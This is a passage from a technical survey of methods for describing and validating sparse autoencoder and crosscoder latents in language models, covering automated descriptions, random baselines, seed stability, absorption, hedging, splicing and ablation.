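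The baseline usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. No training signal is involved, but the output test is close to the evidence behind token change, since both fix the latent at a high value and look at what the model then predicts or writes. A more informative result is that combining all three kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests for Gemma 2. Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Descriptions from promoted tokens scored higher on faithfulness (0.29 against 0.21) but much lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57) than their own descriptions from activating texts.

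The input test is lenient. A latent is usually inactive on unrelated sentences, so a description passes if even one of its five sentences activates the latent. If each sentence has a 50% chance of activating it, the description passes $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$ of the time.

Sometimes describing a latent requires both the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. One latent was active on sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, so it seems to represent phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 latents for which both descriptions had passed both tests, and compared the descriptions by hand. They were similar for 41 latents, complementary for 23 and unrelated for 13. For the other 23, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept.

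Promoted tokens can also help with latents that never activate on the corpus. Texts built from these tokens activated 62% of such latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, but only 9% of those on its MLPs. In most of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Such a short text is an unusual input, so it may not show what the latents do in normal use.

### Training a model to write descriptions

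He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train a model to describe latents and reward it according to how the latents respond. They start with the chat version of the model under study and add the latent's decoder direction to its residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt. First it learns to reproduce descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of latents. The next stage has four steps:

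1. The model writes six candidate descriptions of a latent.
2. Another language model writes four short texts from each candidate.
3. Each candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the best candidate and less likely to produce a clearly worse one.

He et al. run this stage twice. Their main test, generative accuracy, counts how many of ten new texts per description activate the latent at more than half of its recorded maximum. They also use the output test from Gur-Arieh's work and a test in which three human annotators choose which of two similar texts activates a latent. The table's first two columns are for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

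| Source of descriptions | Generative accuracy | Output test | Human choices correct, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 33.9% | 69.3% | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 54.5% | 70.0% | 37.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 71.7% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 76.0% | 43.7 |

Generative accuracy is almost the same quantity as the reward, although it is measured on new latents with differently worded prompts, so the other two columns are better evidence. In the output test, the lead over GPT-5 falls just short of statistical significance. The human test is more convincing because the wrong answers were near misses, but it is small. GPT-4o mini wrote the default descriptions. Using a stronger describing model without special training gives most of the gain over them in generative accuracy and the human test, but only about a third of the gain in the output test.

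Neither the reward nor generative accuracy penalises a description for leaving something out. SAEExplainer described one latent as responding to film titles with the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles activated it at four times its recorded maximum. That is strong evidence that these titles activate the latent, but the latent might also respond to "hates" elsewhere. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per latent, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell, which they attribute to narrower descriptions.

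Narrower descriptions make it easier to tell latents apart. Neuronpedia's default descriptions were unusually similar for 15.9% of pairs of latents with very different decoder directions, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's descriptions.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also describe a latent from its decoder direction, but without the reward. They add the direction to an intermediate layer of a Gemma 3 model and train the later layers to reproduce Neuronpedia descriptions that a judge has rated as coherent, specific and well supported. They then measure how often a judge finds that the new description of a latent not seen in training agrees with Neuronpedia's.

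With 48,000 training examples, the 27-billion-parameter version agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions on 52.3% of a broad sample of latents, and on 56.1% and 80.5% of two samples with stricter quality requirements. The untrained model agreed on only 1.2 to 2.5%. Training and testing both used Neuronpedia's descriptions as the standard, so the results cannot show that the new descriptions are better. Meng and colleagues argue that working from the direction avoids superficial descriptions, but the model learns from descriptions of activating texts and can pick up the recall bias in those descriptions.

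SAEVerbalizer's clearest advantage is that, once trained, it needs no pass over a corpus. It also worked on another dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%. In some of the disagreements, its description was the better one. For example, Neuronpedia described one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer described it as "forever", which was the latent's strongest token in every example.

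### Generating the examples

Activation inversion leaves the describing model alone and replaces the corpus. Given a direction in the residual stream, a trained generator writes texts that activate it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, built one from a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The original model reads each generated text, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the chosen direction $v$ and its activation $h_t$ at any token $t$:

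$$s = \max_t \cos(v, h_t).$$

The test used 512 latents from a dictionary not used in training. In 89% of cases, at least one of eight generated texts activated the latent. For 31% of the latents, the best text activated the latent more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. This test again measures something close to the reward, because an SAE latent's value depends on the cosine between its encoder direction and the activation.

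To test whether the generated texts lead to good descriptions, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write descriptions from either those texts or corpus excerpts. A judge then used the descriptions to classify held-out corpus excerpts. With descriptions from generated texts, the judge accepted only 38% of the excerpts that activated the latent, compared with 71% with descriptions from corpus excerpts, but it was better at rejecting excerpts that did not activate the latent. The descriptions from generated texts are therefore too narrow, whereas descriptions are usually too broad.

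This is probably because the generated texts are too similar. By one measure of diversity, eight of them amounted to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus excerpts. The reward favours the single text that matches best, so for the "don't stop" latent, the generator could write "don't stop" eight times and never "can't stop". Choosing a more varied set from the generated texts did not close the gap.

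Corpus examples are therefore still the better basis for describing most latents. Inversion has a clearer advantage for directions that aren't latents, such as steering vectors. A judge picked the right concept from ten options for 95.8% of the vectors in one set when shown eight texts generated by inversion, and for 61.4% when shown corpus excerpts. A natural language autoencoder, which turns activations directly into prose, reached 92.8%.

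### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

Researchers often look for a latent that represents a behaviour by comparing two sets of texts and taking the latents whose activations differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested latents chosen in this way to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they compared 1,000 texts of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 ordinary texts and kept the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in activation.

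Written reasoning also differs from ordinary text in its wording, with more uses of "wait" and "let's", for example. To test whether such cues were enough to activate the latents, the researchers found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few into ordinary texts. They tried several ways of inserting them and counted the one with the strongest effect. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23 to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

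Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the latents that had passed this test. It proposed what each one responds to and wrote two kinds of counterexample: ordinary texts with the same pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning texts without it. An ordinary text counted if the latent's activation reached half of its maximum on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning latents. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

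This is a strict standard. Tian and colleagues found that even latents with high interpretability scores sometimes fail to activate on very similar texts, so a determined search might find counterexamples for almost any latent. Running the same search on latents with an undisputed meaning would show how informative the result of zero is. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which tests of single latents would not detect. The token insertions are more persuasive because they require no judgement about what counts as reasoning.

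Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason why sparse dictionaries might capture cues more readily than reasoning. Suppose each reasoning text activates one fixed cue direction with strength 1 and also has a varied part, with total strength about 1, spread randomly over many other directions. With an L1 penalty of 0.4, the best code reduces the size of every value by 0.2 and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The cue's value falls to 0.8. If the varied part covers 4 directions, about half of its squared size survives. If it covers 100, each direction has a typical strength of 0.1, and only about 1% of the squared size survives. The calculation assumes that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own, because the code would keep such a direction as easily as it keeps the cue.

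They also steered Gemma 3 12B with the top three latents. The abstract calls the changes minimal, but two of the three latents lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6% and 20.2%. Steering at this strength may simply have disrupted the model, so the drops are not evidence that these latents represent reasoning.

A latent chosen by contrasting two corpora may respond to any difference between them. This is harmless if researchers only want to tell the corpora apart, but it is a mistake to name the latent after the behaviour they had in mind when they chose the texts.

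### A protocol for one latent

Researchers can combine these methods to test a single latent. Suppose they compare reasoning texts with ordinary ones and find a latent whose top examples include "Wait, I dropped a minus sign".

The describing model receives examples from the whole range of activation strengths, along with the tokens that the latent promotes. It then writes at least two competing descriptions, such as "the writer corrects a mistake" and "a sentence that begins with 'wait'".

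The next step is to write near misses and paraphrases that fit one description but not the other, and to decide in advance what activation level counts as active, such as half of the latent's recorded maximum. The counts in this table are invented.

| Example | Corrects a mistake | Begins with "wait" | Active, out of 20 such texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, I dropped a minus sign." | yes | yes | 20 |
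| "Wait, the bus is coming." | no | yes | 18 |
| "Hold on, I dropped a minus sign." | yes | no | 1 |
| "They wait for the bus." | no | no | 0 |

These tests of when the latent activates clearly favour the second description. If the two failures in the second row have something in common, the description needs another condition. The revised version has to be tested on new texts, because texts used to revise a description cannot also test it. Checking the description against unseen corpus excerpts that activate the latent, including weakly, then shows whether it leaves anything out.

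To test a latent's effect, researchers set it to zero, and separately raise it, while the model solves problems. For a baseline, they do the same to random latents, adjusting them to change the model's predictions by a similar amount. If the model writes "wait" less often but corrects just as many mistakes, the latent affects the use of the word and not the ability to correct mistakes. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* provides a statistical test for such paired comparisons. Researchers can stop collecting data at any point without raising the risk of a false positive, and when they test many latents, the method limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

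## Whether training recovers real features

A latent can have an accurate description and still not match any feature of the model, because training may have produced it only to lower the reconstruction error. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Researchers therefore test dictionaries on artificial activations made from known features, compare trained dictionaries with partly random ones, and retrain dictionaries to see whether the same latents come back.

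### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the data. In a Matryoshka SAE, nested parts of the dictionary each have to rebuild the activation without the rest. They then looked for true features that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's decoder direction.

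When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

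This is partly because, with these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so the many rare features add little to the error.

The rest of the explained variance can come from directions that match no feature. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we subtracted that part and repeated the process on the remainder, about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ would be left after twenty steps. An SAE's encoder chooses all its latents in one step, so it cannot choose this well, but training also adjusts the directions. Sparsity is supposed to rule out wrong dictionaries, but a limit of 20 active latents in 100 dimensions is too loose to do so.

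Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on each activation, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They doubt the advantage extends to language models, since TopK did no better than the other types in their later tests on real activations.

They also expect recovery to be harder on more realistic data. But their data is already unusually hard in one respect. With 20 random features present in 100 dimensions, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, nearly half the strength of a present one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions with about 34 present at a time, which gives an error of about 0.21. Its features are also correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only when a general one does.

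On this data, the best SAEs had 4,096 latents that detected their closest true features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974, so the data contained information that the SAEs missed. Good reconstruction again did not guarantee good feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite reconstructing poorly, while SAEs that choose their latents one after another, as in the calculation above, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly.

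Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so the figure of 7 to 9% is not a general estimate of how much SAEs recover. It still shows that 71% explained variance is not evidence of recovery.

### Frozen random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay fixed and only the encoder is trained. The frozen-encoder version does the reverse, except that the encoder can still learn its activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

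The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best latent for a concept, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for one entity with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The causal editing score averages how well the edit works and how well it preserves everything else.

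| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. Trained SAEs did better in the paper's significance tests, which covered three model layers and two SAE types, in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

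Some of the closeness comes from metrics that cannot separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma dictionary five times with different random seeds and calculated that two single probing scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. When the classifier could use five latents, the threshold was 0.012, and the trained SAE scored 0.85 to the frozen decoder's 0.80.

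The editing score has a different weakness. A dictionary that changes nothing should still score about 0.5, because it gets credit for preserving everything. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

The interpretability score comes from a detection test with random negatives, which descriptions can pass even when they are much too broad.

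However, Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data, and those with higher probing scores tended to match the true features better, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. But the scores level off early. With 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends a much less noisy version of the test that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

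### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE overall, and Korznikov and colleagues take its success as evidence that good scores do not require meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting points is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is correct, but a latent can represent a feature without being that close to it.

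Suppose a latent starts at the random direction $r$ and the feature $f$ is perpendicular to it, as it nearly always will be in 2,304 dimensions. The constraint allows the decoder direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f .$$

The latent's cosine with $f$ is 0.6, so 36% of $f$'s squared length lies in the learned direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latent is therefore far more closely aligned with $f$ than chance would predict, even though it would fail the 0.8 threshold from the synthetic test.

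The researchers also tried tighter limits, which leave less room for learning but still some.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned share of squared length | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

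Even at 0.95, a latent can have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. Both frozen-decoder baselines also train the encoder without constraints. The encoder alone determines when a latent is active, and the interpretability and probing tests use only those activations. A latent can therefore learn to respond to sentiment, for example, and pass both tests with a random decoder direction.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control for those two tests. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. So random response patterns have some success on both tests, but clearly less than learned ones.

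The baseline results are therefore strong evidence against the metrics but only weak evidence against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE should report how much it outperforms these baselines.

### Different seeds, different latents

If latents correspond to features that exist independently of the dictionary, training twice on the same data should give much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave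 it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Even with seven more SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. A single dictionary therefore misses patterns that another run would have found.

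Overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many separate minima. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial reply. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than the earlier ones partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

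The unstable latents were also active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region. If several features lie in one plane, an SAE can cover the plane with many different sets of directions, and the random start determines which set it learns. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable latents from one run also accounted well for those from other runs. But these latents effectively spread over about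 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance.

Stable latents may not be real features either, because a training method can produce the same error in every run. SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more stable than TopK SAEs at a similar L0, with 81% of latents stable and only 0.3% unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. In crosscoders, the same penalty makes shared concepts appear exclusive.

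### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained TopK SAEs normally on the activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. For the larger models, the fuzzing scores were about as high as for the trained models. In a control where every occurrence of a token received new random numbers as its embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

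The control suggests that an SAE can recover the sparse structure of text even if the model has learned nothing. Any particular word is absent from most positions, and a random transformer still gives the same token a similar activation each time. Consistent with this, latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few. Latents responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models.

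These latents reflect real information, because the random model's activations carry the identity of the token. But a high description score is not evidence that the model has learned something. Heap and colleagues note that the gap was wider in small models, and that Bricken's team had found clearly different description scores for a trained one-layer model and a random one.

Seed stability distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, but description scores could still be high.

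### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Some failures are predictable from the training objective. The mildest is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Splitting doesn't necessarily make any latent wrong, but it makes the number of "features" found depend on the dictionary's size.

Absorption makes latents misrepresent the model's features. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one. The activation on "lion" is $f_1 + f_2$. An accurate dictionary uses two latents with value 1, for an L1 sum of 2. The "lion" latent can instead absorb the L feature by pointing along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with a value of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the L latent stays at zero. The reconstruction is just as good, and the L1 penalty is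 lower.

*A is for Absorption* proves that the incentive applies at every step along the way. If the "lion" latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the first feature, the L1 sum in this example is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. *A is for Absorption* (2024) requires only that the specific feature sometimes occurs. A limit on the number of active latents creates a similar incentive, because absorption frees one of them. The result is a latent with low feature sensitivity, which looks like "starts with L" but has exceptions nobody would guess from its examples.

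Hedging comes from the reconstruction error instead. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of those features if they are correlated. Take two perpendicular features again, but only one latent. Half of the relevant tokens contain just $f_1$ and half contain both. A latent that points along $f_1$ misses $f_2$, for an average squared error of 0.5. The best direction is about $0.85f_1 + 0.53f_2$, which lowers the error to 0.19. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore produces a mixture rather than the correct direction, even without a sparsity penalty.

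Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold in language models, and suspect that hedging is a main reason SAEs do worse than supervised methods. Results on the synthetic benchmark are consistent with this. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more strongly correlated, explained variance rose, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting features.

Hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries, and splitting increases in wide ones. No width avoids both.

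### No canonical units

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique, complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested this with two methods.

Stitching moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improve the smaller dictionary when added, which shows that it was incomplete. Others can only replace latents it already has. The second method, the meta-SAE, is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It often breaks a latent into a combination of latents like those in a smaller dictionary. An absorbed "lion" latent would be a natural candidate for this decomposition, since its direction is the sum of two others.

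A model might use "lion" as a single unit even if its direction resembles a sum of other directions, so breaking a feature into parts does not prove that the parts are more real than the whole. But the result undermines the idea that one dictionary has the right level of detail. Leask recommends either looking for canonical units by other means or choosing the dictionary width that suits the task.

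### Controlling false discoveries

When researchers search a dictionary of 32,768 latents for those related to some behaviour, many will also be associated with it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the labels. A classifier then receives both, and the copy's weight shows how much weight a latent could get by chance.

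If $W_j$ is the size of latent $j$'s weight minus that of its copy, the method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 .$$

The numerator estimates how many of the selected latents are false discoveries, because a latent without a real association is as likely to score below its copy as above it. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M dictionary on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the method selected 129 as related to sentiment.

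The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but its results do not show this. A latent for Korean text would have no association with the sentiment of English film reviews and could still match a feature perfectly. A selected latent could also be a hedged mixture that happens to predict sentiment. The method controls only errors about whether a latent is associated with a label, and even that guarantee assumes that the latents' values are distributed in a rough bell shape, although most latents are usually at zero.

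### Recovered directions that never activate

Synthetic tests usually count a feature as recovered if a decoder direction matches it, but the encoder determines whether the corresponding latent is active when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this in a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal presented each feature alone, recorded whether the matching latent was active, and set that latent to zero to see whether the model's output for the feature changed.

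In a well-trained TopK SAE, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated, compared with 17 of 22 (77%) in a deliberately poor one. The 77% is a share of all the matched pairs, although the abstract gives it as a share of the features that passed the usual threshold, a cosine of 0.9. Only one of the 17 inactive latents had passed that threshold. In a later run with fixed random settings, which included only recovered features, 3 of 18 latents were inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

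The inactive latents in the later run had cosines of at least 0.98 with their features. In every case, two features pointed in opposite directions, which is how toy models often store pairs of sparse features. The SAE learned one latent for both, and ReLU lets it activate for only one of them. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so the latent counted as a match for both features. Keeping the sign, as Korznikov's recovery measure does, would have revealed these cases without any intervention. In the poor SAE's other failures, the latent stayed inactive because other latents filled the few active places, and only a test of the encoder would reveal that.

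Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven had a matching latent by a looser standard. One of those seven latents never activated, but seven is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens.

### Evidence from crosscoders

All the experiments above used SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues do not claim that the gaps would be the same for crosscoders. SAEs and crosscoders have similar enough training objectives that absorption and hedging should occur in crosscoders too, though perhaps at different rates.

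In model diffing, the five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen were less consistent in their narrow latents than in their broad ones, which resembles the seed dependence of SAEs. In pretraining, the crosscoders for Pythia checkpoints showed feature splitting, and some of their latents were present before the model had been trained, which fits the results for random transformers. A shortage of latents affects exclusive features most, so capacity problems could distort a comparison between models more than a description of one model.

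A full test of crosscoders across random seeds would have to compare encoders as well as decoders, because latents with identical decoders can differ in functional coherence. Two training runs could therefore produce latents that have the same decoder directions but activate on different inputs.

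## Whether the features capture the model's computation

A latent can reappear in every training run and still have little to do with how the model produces its output. Researchers make three claims about how a dictionary relates to the model's computation: its latents reconstruct the model's activations, changing a latent changes the output, and, most ambitiously, the links between latents match the steps of the computation. A dictionary can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another.

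### Splicing reconstructions into the model

Explained variance gives equal weight to every direction in an activation, but the model may depend heavily on a small part of it. Splicing tests whether the dictionary's reconstruction preserves the parts the model uses. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue. They then measure how much the cross-entropy increases. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

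*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that replacing a middle layer's activations with the reconstructions of a TopK SAE with 64 active latents raises cross-entropy loss by 0.08 nats in GPT-2 and 0.24 nats in Pythia-6.9B. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore falls by about 8% in GPT-2 and 21% in Pythia-6.9B.

The average increase in loss can hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose splicing leaves most predictions alone but lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.1 at one token in 200. The loss at that token rises by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which adds only 0.011 to the average. If the model would normally start to refuse a request at that token, splicing has mostly stopped it from refusing.

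Hu and colleagues found a real case of this kind, though without using a dictionary. They replaced all the MLPs in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with those of its base model. On text generated by the reasoning model, the hybrid's top prediction for the next token matched the reasoning model's 71.5% of the time. Even the base model's matched 60.8% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. But when the hybrid generated its own answers to questions, they showed little sign of the long reasoning that distinguishes the reasoning model from its base.

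### Structure in the reconstruction error

In several published SAEs, the activation partly predicts the reconstruction error, so the error is not just random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar fit explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

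Some of the error is therefore systematic. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces of the activation space, which a linear map can easily pick out. They also checked that the map was not mostly correcting for shrinkage.

Bigger dictionaries may not remove the rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed, and only the linearly predictable part shrank. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the one for nonlinear error reconstructed its target less well and had less interpretable latents than the one for linearly predictable error. Splicing out the nonlinear error raised the cross-entropy in proportion to its size, so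 the model's predictions still depend on it.

A slower algorithm that chose the latent values more carefully than the SAE's one-step encoder reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, which suggests that the encoder causes little of it. Adding a linear prediction from the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model reduced the error more. This is mildly encouraging for crosscoders, which already have information from several layers.

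### Massive activations

High explained variance can also come from one unusual direction. In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large activations that attract attention from other tokens, so 70 to 99.9% of the variance at a middle layer can lie along the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well has high explained variance almost regardless of how it handles everything else.

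The extreme case in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is Qwen 2.5 7B, where the dominant direction holds 99.89% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction, which is only about 0.04% of the total. The degradation from splicing in the SAEs was 0.115, higher than for GPT-2, where the SAEs explained less of the total variance but missed only 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

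As a remedy, the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the degradation from splicing in the reconstruction by 44% and lowered the missed share from 33% to 22%. In the other models, the missed share fell by less than a twentieth. For most models, then, the main lesson is to measure the error outside the dominant direction, because the remedy removes little of it.

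### Ablation

Researchers can test whether a latent affects the output by ablating it, which means setting its value to zero on texts where it is active, and measuring how much the output changes. A large change may mean that the model relies on whatever the latent represents, but it can also be a side effect of how the dictionary divides up an activation.

Suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and a token's activation is $(120, 0)$. A dictionary without an L1 penalty can reconstruct this activation using two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with a value of 100. The second entries of their contributions, 80 and −80, cancel. If we set one latent to zero, the reconstruction becomes $(60, 80)$ or $(60, -80)$, which has a large second entry that the original activation lacks. The model's predictions may get much worse even though the model never used either latent's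 direction as a unit of computation.

This happens in trained SAEs. In GPT-2, ablating one latent raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) by 17%. In five models with a dominant direction, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose ablation did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. In four of these models, removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100% of the damage done by full ablation, which broken cancellation explains well.

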